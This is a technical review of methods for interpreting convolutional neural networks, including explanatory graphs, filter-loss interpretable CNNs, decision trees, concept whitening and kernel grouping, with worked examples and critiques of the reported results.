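Edges connect each node to 15 nodes in the layer above. An edge means that two patterns tend to be active in the same images, usually at a certain distance and direction from each other. In the horse graph, for example, an edge might connect an ear to the face. Nodes in high layers usually represent large parts, and nodes in low layers represent smaller, simpler shapes that can form those parts.

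### Dividing a kernel's activations among its nodes

The method uses a mixture model, which treats a set of points as coming from several overlapping sources and estimates how likely each source is to have produced each point. Here the points are the positions where a kernel is active, and the sources are its nodes. A stronger activation counts as more points. An activation with the normalised value f counts as

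F = β · max(f, 0)

points, where β is a constant that Zhang and colleagues set to 1. For a kernel with N nodes, the probability of a point at position p is

P(p) = [P(p | node 1) + … + P(p | node N) + P(p | noise)] / (N + 1)

The noise term is a dummy component with the same value at every position. It accounts for activations far from where any node should be. The method searches for the node positions and edges that maximise the product of P(p)^F over all positions in all training images.

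The probability for a node V depends on the layer above. Suppose V usually lies at μ_V and is connected to an upper node V′ that usually lies at μ_V′. If the method finds V′ at position p_V′ in a particular photograph, it expects V at

μ_V + (p_V′ − μ_V′)

In other words, if the face is 20 pixels further right than usual, the ear should be too. The probability of finding V at another position falls off from this point in a bell curve, or Gaussian, with a spread of σ_V′. The method combines the M curves from all connected upper nodes by multiplying them and taking the M-th root:

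P(p | V) ∝ [product over all V′ of Gaussian(p; μ_V + p_V′ − μ_V′, σ_V′²)]^(1/M)

The result is again a bell curve, centred on an average of the M predictions that gives more weight to upper nodes with a small spread. For example, if an upper node with a spread of 5 has moved 12 pixels and one with a spread of 10 has moved 2 pixels, their weights are 1/25 and 1/100, and the expected shift is 10 pixels. The method measures all positions in pixels of the original image so that it can compare layers of different sizes.

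### A kernel with two activations

As a toy example, suppose positions lie along a line and a kernel has a head node expected at 20 and a neck node expected at 60, both with a spread of 10. In one photograph, the kernel is equally active at 25 and 58. The height of a node's curve, relative to its peak, is exp(−distance²/200), where distance is measured from the node's expected position. Ignoring noise for now, the nodes share each activation in proportion to these heights.

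| Activation at | Height of head curve | Height of neck curve | Head node's share | Neck node's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.8825 | 0.0022 | 99.75% | 0.25% |
| 58 | 0.0007 | 0.9802 | 0.07% | 99.93% |

Each node then moves towards the activations assigned to it. If it moves all the way to their weighted average, the head node goes from 20 to 25.0 and the neck node from 60 to 57.9. Alternating between sharing out activations among the nodes and moving the nodes is called expectation-maximisation, or EM. Zhang and colleagues use a variant in which each node moves in the same direction, but the step size depends on a learning rate. They add up the steps over all training images and repeat the process 20 times.

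If the noise component's constant value is a tenth of the peak height, it also takes about 10% of the activation at 25 and 9% of the one at 58. It would take 99.7% of a stray activation at 100, so that activation would hardly move either node.

In another photograph, the horse stands 20 further to the right, so the head activates the kernel at 45 and the neck at 78. If the expected positions stayed fixed at 20 for the head and 60 for the neck, the neck node would get 88% of the head's activation. But if the upper-layer nodes have also moved by 20, the expected positions become 40 and 80, and the shares are the same as in the table.

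### Learning from the top down

The method learns the top layer first because lower nodes depend on upper ones. Top nodes have no layer above them, so their expected positions are fixed points in the image. The method then locates every top node in every training image and uses the results to learn the next layer down. In each round, it updates the nodes' positions and then chooses, one at a time, the 15 upper nodes that best help predict where the activations occur.

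To find a node in a new image, the method searches its kernel's channel for the position with the highest product of activation strength and probability. With a spread of 10, an activation of 3 at a distance of 20 from the expected position scores 3 × 0.135 = 0.41, and an activation of 1 at a distance of 5 scores 0.88. The method therefore chooses the weaker activation, which a search for the kernel's highest peak would miss.

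The model identifies a pattern only by its kernel and position, so it cannot guarantee a one-to-one match between nodes and parts. If a kernel responds to beaks in some photographs and to leaves at the same relative position in others, both kinds of activation go to the same node. Conversely, the top layer needs two nodes for a horse's head, because the head is at one end of the picture when the horse faces left and at the other end when it faces right. Experiments are needed to show whether each node keeps to one part in practice.

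### Testing whether a node keeps to one part

Zhang and colleagues built graphs for VGG-16, two ResNets and the encoder of a VAE-GAN, a network that learns to reconstruct and generate images. They used 37 animal categories in total, but ran the two tests of whether each node consistently represents one part on networks trained on the CUB-200-2011 bird images.

#### Human ratings

In one test, people rated the purity of each node. Zhang and colleagues located the node in all images and kept the highest-scoring results that together made up 30% of the node's total score. Raters then counted how many of these showed the same part of the bird. They also rated the kernels this way, using either all of a kernel's activations or only its highest peak in each image. The researchers report that the nodes represented parts much more clearly than the kernels did.

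The comparison somewhat favours the graph. To average over equal numbers, the researchers compared all the kernels in a layer with the same number of top-scoring nodes. In the VGG-16 layer they tested, they compared 512 kernels with the best 512 of 20,480 nodes. A node scores high when strong activations occur near its expected position, so this choice tends to exclude erratic nodes. The ratings support the claim that the graph contains many clear part patterns, but they are weaker evidence about a typical node.

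#### Location instability

The other test needs no raters. If a node always marks the same part, such as the shoulder, its distance from the head should vary little between birds. For each image, Zhang and colleagues measured the distances d from the node's position to the marked head, back and tail, and divided them by the image's diagonal. They define location instability as

(SD of d_head + SD of d_back + SD of d_tail) / 3

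where SD is the standard deviation across images. For example, distances to the head of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14 have a standard deviation of 0.016. If the node lands on the tail in the third image and the distance there is 0.60, the standard deviation rises to 0.23.

Zhang and Zhu point out that the part does not need a name. Unlike Network Dissection, the measure therefore needs no list of concepts. The table gives the average instability of kernels and nodes.

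| Network | Kernels | Graph nodes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.1398 | 0.0638 | 54% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1328 | 0.0848 | 36% |
| ResNet-152 | 0.1346 | 0.0858 | 36% |
| VAE-GAN encoder | 0.1944 | 0.1066 | 45% |

In a 224×224-pixel image, the VGG-16 figures correspond to about 44 pixels for kernels and 20 pixels for nodes. Two older methods for finding part detectors scored 0.1341 and 0.2291.

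The improvement is large and appears in all four networks, but part of it follows from the design, because the method selects activations at stable relative positions and the test measures that same stability. In photographs cropped to the bird, even a detector that always marked the same spot in the frame might score fairly well, because heads and tails often appear in similar places. Zhang and colleagues did not compare their method with such a detector. They also tested only the 500 top-scoring nodes, less than 1% of VGG-16's 61,440, against the 500 most active kernels, more than a tenth of all its kernels. For each node or kernel, they used only the 20 images with the highest scores.

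### Naming parts with an And-Or graph

The nodes of an explanatory graph have no names, so somebody has to mark at least a few bird heads to find out which nodes belong to the head. Zhang and colleagues connect the nodes to named parts with a second, smaller kind of graph called an And-Or graph.

An Or node chooses between alternatives, and an And node combines components. The graph for "head" has four layers:

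- At the top, an Or node for the head chooses between several templates, such as a head seen from the front and one seen from the side.
- Each template is an And node that combines many part patterns.
- Each part pattern is an Or node that chooses one of the positions in its kernel's channel.
- At the bottom are the individual activations at these positions.

For a new image, the calculation runs from the bottom up. Each pattern takes the score of its best position, each template adds up the scores of its patterns, and the head takes the template with the highest total. Each pattern's position also gives an estimate of the head's centre. For example, if the corner of the beak is at 100 along a horizontal line and is usually 15 to the left of the centre, its estimate is 115. If the eye is at 122 and is usually 5 to the right of the centre, its estimate is 117. The centre is therefore probably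 at about 116.

#### The earlier part graphs

In *Growing Interpretable Part Graphs on ConvNets via Multi-Shot Learning*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2016) had already built And-Or graphs on top of a trained VGG-16, but without an explanatory graph. They marked a part in 3 to 12 images and searched nine convolutional layers for patterns related to it. A good pattern had to fit the marked examples, appear often in unmarked images, and stay close to both its usual position and the part. Each pattern could move within a square of about 75×75 pixels. Each template had about 4,576 patterns on average.

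This method worked almost as well with three marked examples as with twelve. On six kinds of animals from the PASCAL VOC Part dataset, it placed the centre of the head inside the marked box in 73.0% of images when given three examples and 75.1% when given twelve. Fast R-CNN, a standard object detector, improved from 32.7% to 54.5% with the same increase in examples. Zhang and colleagues explain that the network has already learned the patterns from many images, so the marked examples are needed only to select the right patterns.

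Later versions involved people more directly. In one that Zhang and Zhu describe, the computer selects objects that the current graph explains poorly, and a person marks the part in them. This version matched or beat Fast R-CNN with between a sixth and a third of the annotations. In another, people delete selected patterns that are unrelated to the part. This step improved the results, which suggests that the automatic selection includes mistakes.

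#### Finding heads from three examples

With an explanatory graph, the And-Or graph selects from patterns already learned without any marked parts. Zhang and colleagues used three marked bird heads, one for each template, and gave each template a tenth of all nodes, or 6,144. The selection favours high-scoring nodes near the marked head, but only loosely. A node 30% of the image's width away still keeps 61% of its weight, so a head template can include patterns on the neck or back.

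The table gives the average error in locating heads, as a normalised distance between the predicted and the true centre.

| Images | Patterns from the explanatory graph | Patterns mined with marked parts | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200-2011 birds | 0.0862 | 0.0915 | 0.2333 |
| Six PASCAL animals | 0.1765 | 0.1767 | 0.244 |
| 30 ImageNet animals | 0.1250 | 0.1344 | 0.184 |

On birds, the explanatory graph had an error of 0.0862, compared with 0.2333 for the best other method, which selects whole kernels to represent a part. This gap seems to support part patterns over kernels, but the And-Or graphs built by the 2016 method (middle column) already had most of this advantage. The explanatory graph reduced their error by 6% on birds, 7% on the ImageNet animals and almost nothing on the PASCAL animals. Its main benefit is that the same patterns can be used for any part, without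 a new search through the network each time.

*Explanatory Graphs for CNNs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018), a longer journal version of the work, adds a stricter test that counts a result as correct only if the predicted box and the marked box have an IoU of at least 0.5. The graph correctly located 20.3% of heads on the PASCAL animals and 39.1% on the ImageNet animals, compared with 15.5% and 31.9% for Fast R-CNN. But it did worse than the best rival on cows, horses and sheep. Zhang and colleagues note that their method finds the centre of a part without properly modelling its size.

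These tests show that the patterns contain reliable information about where parts are, but not that the network uses that information to classify the image.

### No negated parts

Townsend and colleagues object that explanations from these graphs can mention only parts that are present. An edge in an explanatory graph means that two patterns occur together, and no type of edge shows that one pattern occurs when another is missing. The graph therefore has no equivalent of ERIC's rule for streets, which includes the condition "not grass".

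A network can use the absence of a part as evidence. Later layers have negative weights, so a kernel that responds to red feathers can lower the score of a brown species. The graph may include the red feathers as a node, but it cannot show that their absence helped the brown species' score.

Townsend and colleagues acknowledge that ERIC has the opposite weakness, since it cannot separate concepts that share a kernel. They suggest combining the two methods. For example, one could treat a node as "off" when its score is low and learn rules from the nodes instead of the kernels. The objection therefore applies more to the graph's current form than to the idea of splitting kernels. The journal version, which appeared before ERIC, has no negated parts either.

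### One category at a time

Each explanatory graph covers a single category. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned VGG-16 to distinguish that category from background images, then built the graph from photographs of the category. As in the earlier part graphs, they treated all 200 species in CUB-200-2011 as one category, "bird".

The bird graph therefore describes a network that only has to detect birds. It cannot explain why a photograph is classified as a clay-colored sparrow and not a field sparrow, as ProtoPNet tries to do on the same dataset. The task may also affect how much the kernels mix, since a network that distinguishes species may need to keep heads and necks apart, while one that only detects birds gains little from doing so. The experiments do not compare the two kinds of network. The journal version again builds a separate graph for each category.

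### Node counts set by hand

Zhang and colleagues begin by asking how many patterns each kernel has learned, but their method cannot determine this because they choose the number themselves. They assign 20 nodes to every kernel in VGG-16's thirteenth layer, however many parts it responds to.

The number of nodes a kernel has is not evidence of how many concepts it represents. Every node has the same fixed weight, 1/(N + 1). In many other mixture models, by contrast, the weights are learned, so a source that explains little can fade to almost nothing. If a kernel responds only to beaks, several of its nodes may fit the beak and share its activations, and others may fit weak noise. If it responds to more than 20 parts, some nodes have to cover several.

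Low-scoring nodes are less of a problem for finding parts, because the And-Or graph uses only selected nodes. The journal version keeps the same fixed numbers for all the networks.

### Cropped animals

All the experiments use photographs cropped to the animal. Zhang and colleagues defended the cropping in the earlier work, arguing that networks already detect whole objects well and that a fair test of finding parts should not depend on finding the object first.

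Cropping also matters for the explanatory graph, because nodes in the top layer have fixed expected positions and all other nodes depend on them. In a full photograph, a bird's head might be anywhere, so a bell curve around one fixed point would predict its position poorly. In a crop, the head is usually near an edge, and its position varies much less. The method would need another way to anchor its top layer before it could work on uncropped scenes.

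Zhang and colleagues chose animals because parts are harder to locate on flexible bodies than on rigid objects. But animals also have a fixed arrangement of parts, which suits a model based on relative position. The experiments on scene classifiers used bedrooms and streets, where the arrangement varies; a lamp, for example, can stand on either side of a bed.

### A description that makes no predictions

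ERIC's rules output a class, so one can measure their fidelity to the original network. An explanatory graph outputs only the positions of parts, not a class score. Zhang and colleagues call the graph a rough representation of the network and report no measure of how well it accounts for the network's decisions.

The graph also doesn't use the network's weights. An edge from an ear to a face means that the two activations occur together at a stable distance, not that one contributes to the other. Two kernels could be connected by an edge even if the weight between them were zero, because horses have both ears and faces.

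One experiment comes close to testing whether the patterns are connected to the classifier's decision. Zhang and colleagues kept the activations in a layer that matched the top 10% of patterns, set the others to zero, and had a separate network reconstruct the photograph from what remained. The reconstructions showed the animal but not the background. Passing the same reduced activations through the classifier's remaining layers would have shown whether these patterns were enough for its decision, but the researchers do not report doing so.

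The journal version adds a comparison with Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to highlight the regions that most affect a class score. The graph's heat maps cover the whole animal fairly evenly, while Grad-CAM concentrates on the most distinctive parts. Zhang and colleagues present the even coverage as an advantage. It helps with listing the parts a network can detect, but explaining why the network chose a class requires knowing which parts mattered.

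The graph may also omit some of what the network relies on. It treats background activations without a stable position as noise, even if the network uses them, as when it recognises a gull partly by the water behind it. The journal version acknowledges that textures remain hard to separate, although a texture such as striped plumage can identify a species.

A list of parts would not explain the decisions of one network that Zhang and Zhu themselves describe. The network was trained to recognise facial attributes, and its score for "lipstick" hardly changed when researchers covered the mouth or pasted in a different one, because it relied on other features such as the eyes. An explanatory graph of this network might well contain clear nodes for both the mouth and the eyes, but it would not show that the lipstick score depended on the eyes.

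## The view that training should make each kernel hold one part

Ordinary training does not push a network to represent a cat's head and legs in separate kernels, since a kernel that responds to both may be just as useful for recognising cats. An explanatory graph separates such mixtures after training. Zhang and colleagues designed their 2017 interpretable network to prevent them by adding a penalty to the training objective. On this view, the one-to-one assumption fails for ordinary networks, but training can make each kernel stand for one part, although several kernels could still stand for the same part.

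Like the explanatory graph, the method does not need the parts in the images to be marked. It assumes that a part such as the head appears once in a photograph of an animal. A kernel that detects cat heads should therefore have one peak in its channel for a photograph of a cat and none for a photograph of another animal.

### Templates with a single peak

The penalty, called the filter loss, compares each channel with a set of templates. A channel with n×n positions has n² positive templates, one for each place where the peak could be. In the template for a peak at position μ, the value at a position d steps away (counting horizontal and vertical steps) is

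t = τ · max(1 − β · d/n, −1)

where τ is a small positive constant and β is 4. A single negative template, with −τ everywhere, describes the channel of an image that lacks the part.

On a 3×3 grid, a positive template has τ at the peak, −τ/3 next to it and −τ further away. On a 14×14 grid, the values stay positive up to three steps from the peak, so a part can cover several cells.

A channel's score for a template is the sum of the products of their matching entries. As a toy example with τ = 1, suppose one 3×3 channel has an activation of 4 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and another has an activation of 4 in both the top left and bottom right corners. The table gives the scores and the resulting probability of each template, assuming all ten start out equally likely and have the same normalising constant.

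| Template | Score, one peak | Probability | Score, two peaks | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak at top left | 4 | 98.8% | 0 | 49.5% |
| Peak at bottom right | −4 | 0.03% | 0 | 49.5% |
| Peak just right of top left | −1.3 | 0.5% | −5.3 | 0.2% |
| Negative template | −4 | 0.03% | −8 | 0.02% |

The channel with one peak clearly fits one template. With two peaks, each peak cancels the other's score, and the two positions are equally likely. Entropy measures this uncertainty and is 0 when one position is certain. Over the nine positions, it is 0.08 for one peak and 0.76 for two, so the loss is lower for the single peak. Zhang and colleagues set τ to 0.5/n², which is 0.056 on this grid, so in their network the activations would have to be 72 instead of 4 to give the same scores.

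### The loss as mutual information

The filter loss for one kernel is the negative mutual information between its channels X, collected over the training images, and the templates T:

Loss = −MI(X; T) = −Σ_T p(T) Σ_x p(x|T) · log(p(x|T)/p(x))

Here p(x|T) = exp(score of x for T)/Z_T, and Z_T is the sum of exp(score) over all training images. Mutual information is high when knowing the template says a lot about the channel. The same loss can be written as three terms:

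Loss = −H(T) + H(part present or absent | X) + Σ_x p(present, x) · H(position | x)

H stands for entropy. The first term is a constant. The second term is low when each channel clearly fits either the positive templates or the negative one, which encourages a kernel to respond to only one category. The last term is low when no channel has more than one peak, as in the toy example.

A completely silent channel scores 0 for every template, so the constants Z_T determine which template fits it best. Images with strong peaks make Z_T large for the positive templates but not for the negative one, so the negative template fits best.

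To simplify training, Zhang and colleagues assign each kernel to the category whose images activate it most on average. For images of that category, the target is the template centred on the kernel's highest activation, so the loss strengthens activations near that peak and weakens those further away. For all other images, the target is the negative template, so the loss weakens all of the kernel's activations.

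### The mask

The network also applies a mask whenever it processes an image. The mask finds the highest activation in a channel, multiplies the channel by the positive template centred there, and sets negative values to zero. If the two activations in the toy example were 4 and 3.9, the mask would keep the 4 and delete the 3.9.

The category of a new photograph is not known in advance, so the network applies a positive template to every image. Even if the photograph lacks the part, the template keeps the kernel's peak. Later layers therefore receive one peak per kernel, even if the kernel responds to several things.

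### Clearer kernels, and where the gain comes from

Zhang and colleagues modified the top convolutional layer of AlexNet and three VGG networks in this way and added another such layer above it. They trained most of the networks to separate one animal category from other images, using photographs cropped to the animal. They again treated the birds in CUB-200-2011 as one category.

One test adapts Network Dissection. A kernel matches a part in an image if its strongest activations and the marked part have an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.2, which is stricter than the original limit. The kernel's "part interpretability" is the share of images in which it matches its best part. The other test, location instability, measures how much a kernel's distance from marked parts varies. *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a longer journal version,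 added a fairer comparison with networks that had an extra ordinary layer.

| Network | Interpretability, ordinary | Interpretability, filter loss and mask | Instability, ordinary | Instability, extra ordinary layer | Instability, filter loss and mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.348 | 0.654 | 0.150 | 0.118 | 0.070 |
| VGG-M | 0.357 | 0.708 | 0.148 | 0.107 | 0.065 |
| VGG-S | 0.257 | 0.390 | 0.148 | 0.103 | 0.073 |
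| VGG-16 | 0.495 | 0.770 | 0.137 | 0.097 | 0.076 |

The interpretability columns are averages over six animal categories in PASCAL, and the instability columns are for birds. Both measures improved for every network, but adding an ordinary layer alone accounts for between two fifths and two thirds of the drop in instability.

The mask seems to account for most of the rest. For VGG-16 on the PASCAL animals, instability was 0.094 with the mask alone and 0.096 with the mask and the filter loss. The filter loss made more difference in the lower of the two modified layers, where instability was 0.139 for ordinary kernels, 0.134 with the mask alone and 0.126 with both.

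Zhang and colleagues also measured purity, the share of a kernel's activation that lies near its peak before the mask removes the rest. The filter loss raised purity from 37% to 57% in VGG-16 and from 22% to 41% in VGG-S. So even after this training, about half of a kernel's activation lies elsewhere in the image. The description "one kernel, one part" therefore fits the masked channels much better than the kernels themselves. Explanations based on masked channels can still be faithful, because later layers receive only those channels.

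The kernels became more specific to one category but still responded to others. In one multi-category VGG-16 trained with the loss, their peak activation averaged 949 for their own category and 82 for the rest, compared with 41 and 13 without the loss. In VGG-S, the averages were 32 and 10.5 even with the loss.

When the researchers named the kernels of the bird network by hand, 37% represented the torso, 21% the neck and 19% the head. In the horse network, 75% represented the torso. So many kernels represent the same part. The names are approximate, because a kernel may represent half a head or the area where the torso meets the tail.

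### Accuracy and residual networks

Networks that recognised a single category always lost some accuracy. VGG-16 fell from 98.7% to 95.4% on the PASCAL animals, more than tripling its error rate, and from 98.9% to 96.5% on birds. AlexNet lost only 0.2 percentage points on birds.

With six animals to tell apart, accuracy rose from 81.9% to 88.0% for VGG-M and from 89.7% to 91.6% for VGG-16. Zhang and colleagues suggest that kernels with a clear meaning early in training make the rest of the learning easier. The gain could also come from the extra layer, which the ordinary networks in this comparison lacked. The results for thirty animals are less informative because accuracy is averaged over thirty yes-or-no outputs per image, so a network that always output "no" would score 96.7%. VGG-M improved from 96.7% to 98.0% on this measure.

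Interpretable networks were also slightly easier to fool with small, deliberate changes to the pixels. The average change needed was 20% smaller for VGG-M and 4% smaller for VGG-16. The researchers attribute this to the kernels ignoring textures.

Both papers leave out residual networks such as ResNet, whose skip connections add a layer's input to its output. One channel then sums the results of several kernels, so a loss on that channel no longer applies to a single kernel. *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) later applied the method to ResNet-18. Accuracy on single PASCAL animals fell from 97.8% to 93.3%, a larger drop than for VGG-16.

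### A decision tree over part kernels

An explanatory graph lists parts but does not show how they affect a prediction. If each kernel represents one part, one can calculate how much each part adds to the class score. *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) does this for networks trained with the filter loss.

The layers above the part kernels consist of weighted sums and ReLUs. For any one photograph, each ReLU either passes its value on or outputs zero, so the class score y reduces to a weighted sum of the activations. Since each channel has a single peak, a single number x can stand for the whole channel:

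y ≈ g₁x₁ + g₂x₂ + … + g_D x_D + b

A kernel's weight g is how much the score changes for each unit of the kernel's activation. For example, a head kernel with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1.0 to the score.

The weights differ between photographs. A network may rely on the head for a standing bird and on the wings for a flying one. The tree groups such cases into "decision modes". At first, every training photograph of the category is a leaf with its own weights. The algorithm then repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger least reduces the separation between the category and other images. Each merged group gets an average set of weights and keeps only the kernels that matter most.

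For a new photograph, one starts at the top of the tree and follows the branches whose weights are most similar to the photograph's own. Each level gives the same kind of explanation in more detail than the level above, unlike the questions in ProtoTree or ERIC. To put the explanation into words, the researchers assign each kernel to a named part, such as the nearest marked part of the bird, and add up the kernels' contributions for each part.

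The table shows how well the tree matches a VGG-16 bird network that has an accuracy of 96.5%.

| Level of the tree | Decision modes | Accuracy (%) | Error in class score (% of range) | Overlap with true kernel contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 5 | 91.5 | 7.5 | 0.21 |
| 10th | 64 | 88.3 | 10.1 | 0.28 |
| 100th | 430 | 88.9 | 8.3 | 0.37 |
| Leaves | One per photograph | 85.3 | 0 | 1.00 |

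Five modes are few enough to read, and they predict the score fairly well, but the contributions they give for individual kernels overlap with the true ones by only 21%. For AlexNet, the overlap was 47%. The leaves match perfectly because each holds the exact weights of its own photograph. They classify worst because those weights come only from birds and were never fitted to reject other images.

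The tree estimates the contributions of whole parts more accurately. The researchers switched off all kernels for a part, measured the change in the score, and compared it with the tree's estimate. With five modes, the error averaged 1.3% of the score, ranging from 0.4% for the forehead to 2.8% for the breast. Whether these errors are small depends on the size of the contributions, which Zhang and colleagues do not report alongside them. They call the tree approximate because it drops minor kernels and because the filter loss ties kernels to parts only roughly.

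### What the filter loss assumes

The negative template ties each kernel to one category, which makes sense only if categories do not share parts. Zhang and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that a dog's eye and a cat's eye have different surroundings. The assumption is harder to defend for similar species. A kernel for red wings could help identify several birds, but the loss would weaken its response to all but one of them. ProtoPNet's separation cost causes the same problem for prototypes.

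Reserving each kernel for one category also leaves few kernels per category when there are many categories. A layer with 512 kernels has about 85 for each of six animals and 17 for each of thirty, but only two or three for each of the 200 bird species. The journal version acknowledges that many categories would require either a much larger layer or a loss of accuracy. Neither version includes a network trained to tell the bird species apart, so the method has not been tested on the task for which ProtoPNet was built.

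The loss also treats a shape that repeats within an image as a texture rather than a part. The two peaks in the toy example could be a cat's eyes, and the loss would then penalize a kernel for "eye". Zhang and colleagues expect the left and right eyes to get separate kernels, because their surroundings are mirror images. This may work for eyes, but a bird's striped plumage repeats the same pattern many times, and they accept that the method is unsuitable for textures. The method also requires one animal per photograph, since a second bird would add a second head.

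### An axis for each concept

Concept whitening uses concepts named in advance instead of parts the network finds during training. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, collect example images of each concept and train the network so that each concept has its own axis, or channel, in a chosen layer. These images can come from a different dataset than the one used for classification.

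They argue that an ordinary latent space may not separate concepts in the first place. If all its points lie far from the origin on one side, the directions from the origin to "bed" and to "person" will be nearly the same. Whitening removes this problem by shifting and rescaling the space:

ψ(z) = W(z − μ), where WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

Here μ is the average latent vector and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the channels vary together. After whitening, every channel has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and no two channels are correlated.

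Any rotation of a whitened space is still white, so the method can choose the rotation that best fits the concepts. It looks for axes q₁, q₂, … at right angles to one another that maximise

Σ_j (average of q_jᵀψ(z) over the example images of concept j)

For example, if the whitened "bed" images average (0.6, 0.8) and the "person" images average (−0.8, 0.6), a rotation can move both averages exactly onto the two axes. If the "person" images averaged (0.8, 0.6), no rotation could do this, because the two directions would be only 16 degrees apart. Random rotations of AlexNet's channels weakened their match with concepts, but concept whitening searches for a rotation that improves it.

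The module replaces a batch normalization layer, and a pretrained network needs only one more pass through the training data. On a dataset of 365 kinds of scene, it changed the accuracy of four networks by between −0.6 and +0.2 points. The researchers also divided the similarity between images of different concepts by the similarity between images of the same concept. This ratio averaged 0.94 in an ordinary ResNet-18, so the concepts were barely separate, and 0.35 after whitening with seven concepts.

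A labelled axis does not always represent its label. In the second layer of the network, the "airplane" axis responded most to white or grey objects on a blue background, because a layer that early could not recognise an aeroplane and this was the closest feature it could detect. Most axes have no label, since the experiments used only a few concepts at a time, and these unlabelled axes can respond to any mixture of concepts.

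#### Axes for unnamed concepts

Barton, Le and colleagues address the unlabelled axes in a 2026 version of the method, described in *Multi-Granularity Concept Whitening for Neural Network Interpretability*. They reserve a block of axes for each broad concept, such as "beak". Some axes in the block have specific labels, such as "hooked beak", and at least one has no specific label. If an image has only the label "beak", training strengthens whichever axis in the block already responds most to the image. An earlier hierarchical version by Dai and others needed labelled examples for every axis.

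In one experiment, the block for the colour of the nape had labelled axes for black, green, red and white. Blue napes appeared only among the general examples, but the free axis came to respond to them. The "green" axis did less well, because several of its top images showed birds in front of green leaves.

Barton and colleagues measured purity as the probability that an image with a concept activates that concept's axis more than an image without it. Random guessing would give 0.5. With 36 bird concepts, the average was 0.82, compared with 0.67 for the original method in the same layer. With everyday objects, the two methods were about equal in deep layers, perhaps because animals and sports equipment are easier to separate than a bird's nape and back.

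The size of the gain is uncertain. For the same birds, network type and layer, another table gives a purity of only 0.62 when each concept is compared with all the others, and 0.87 when it is compared only with others in its block. The definitions do not explain the gap between 0.82 and 0.62. The change in classification accuracy depended on the layer, but most losses were below two points and all were below five.

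### A group of kernels for each concept

Shen and colleagues, including Quanshi Zhang from the filter-loss papers, object that the filter loss restricts kernels to small, roughly round areas. They also doubt that networks represent a part with a single kernel. Their loss divides the kernels into groups and encourages each group to respond to one part or region of any shape.

The similarity s of two kernels is the correlation between their channels plus 1, so it ranges from 0 to 2. For groups A₁ to A_K, the loss is

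Loss = −Σ_k (sum of s over pairs within A_k) / (sum of s between A_k and all kernels)

Suppose four kernels form two groups of two, with a correlation of 0.8 within each group and 0 between groups. Including each kernel's similarity to itself, the similarities within a group sum to 7.6, and those between the group's kernels and all kernels sum to 11.6, a ratio of 0.66. If the correlation between groups falls to −0.5, the ratio rises to 0.79. The loss therefore rewards groups that are active in different places. Training alternates between adjusting the weights and regrouping the kernels with a standard clustering algorithm.

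Shen and colleagues measured how consistently each kernel responds to the same marked part. Ordinary kernels were little more consistent than randomly shuffled channels, and grouped kernels were more consistent than both ordinary kernels and those trained with the filter loss. On single PASCAL animals, VGG-16 reached 97.1% with grouping and 95.4% with the filter loss. On all six animals at once, it reached 87.5% with grouping and 91.6% with the filter loss.

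#### Grouping in concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts from the image and then predicts the class from that list alone. For birds, the list might include "hooked beak" and "red belly". People must label these concepts in the training data, but a user can then correct a wrong concept and see the class change.

But the step from image to concept remains opaque. Huang, Lai and Yue (2026), in *Towards more holistic interpretability*, show that a model may predict a throat attribute from the head and bill, or from the background. Their lightweight disentangled concept bottleneck model applies the grouping loss to the kernels and trains the groups of kernels to predict the concepts.

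Their version simplifies the similarity measure by averaging each channel over the whole image before calculating correlations, so it ignores where a kernel is active. If most photographs show both a beak and a tail, a beak kernel and a tail kernel will have correlated averages and may end up in the same group. The bird model also has only 16 groups for 112 concepts, an average of seven per group, so each group can at best represent a family of concepts.

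On birds, grouping raised the class accuracy of a ResNet-18 bottleneck model from 60.8% to 66.2%, but raised its concept accuracy only from 92.2% to 92.9%. Huang and colleagues also pasted 200 birds onto unrelated backgrounds. Class accuracy fell from 55.5% to 22.5% without grouping and from 58.0% to 31.5% with it, so grouping made the classes less dependent on the background. But concept accuracy fell by about as much with grouping (5.5%) as without it (4.8%), which is little evidence that grouping tied the concepts more closely to the bird.

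## How many concepts a kernel holds

The three approaches differ on how many concepts a kernel holds. ERIC's rules are easy to read only if each kernel holds one concept. The explanatory graph assigns each kernel between 10 and 40 part patterns, and Zhang and colleagues designed the filter loss to reduce that number to one.

A concept spread over several kernels and a kernel that responds to several concepts are separate problems, so each needs its own evidence.

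### Concepts that need several kernels

Townsend and colleagues concede that kernels and concepts may be related many-to-many, citing *Relating Input Concepts to Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* (Xie, Sarker and colleagues, 2017). Xie and colleagues used an AlexNet trained on scenes, with 256 channels in its last convolutional layer, and traced each channel's activity back to the pixels that caused it. For each object that people had marked in a photograph, they picked the channel whose pixels best matched the object, then kept adding channels until the next one improved the overlap (IoU) by no more than 0.01. Across 800 photographs with 370 concepts, the average overlap was 0.315. In one bedroom, the overlap was 0.802 for the bed and 0.225 for the stairs.

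This is weak evidence against the assumption. Xie and colleagues took for granted that networks spread concepts over many channels, so they did not compare their groups with single channels. The comparison would also have been unfair, because the search adds a channel only when it raises the score, and it picks a new group for every image. Their most relevant observation is a single example, a channel that seems to respond to a cat's face or fur in one photograph and to nothing on the cat in another.

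Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, ran a fairer test. For each concept, they compared the best single kernel in a layer with a weighted combination of all the layer's kernels. They mainly studied an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, and took their concepts from Broden, the labelled collection behind Network Dissection. A kernel counts as "on" at a position if its activation there is among its top 0.5%. The combination marks a position as "dog", for example, if

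w₁ · on₁ + w₂ · on₂ + … + w_K · on_K > 0

where on_k is 1 or 0 and the weights w are learned separately for each concept. Fong and Vedaldi chose the best kernel and learned the weights on one set of images and scored both on another, so the combination could not win just by having more numbers to adjust.

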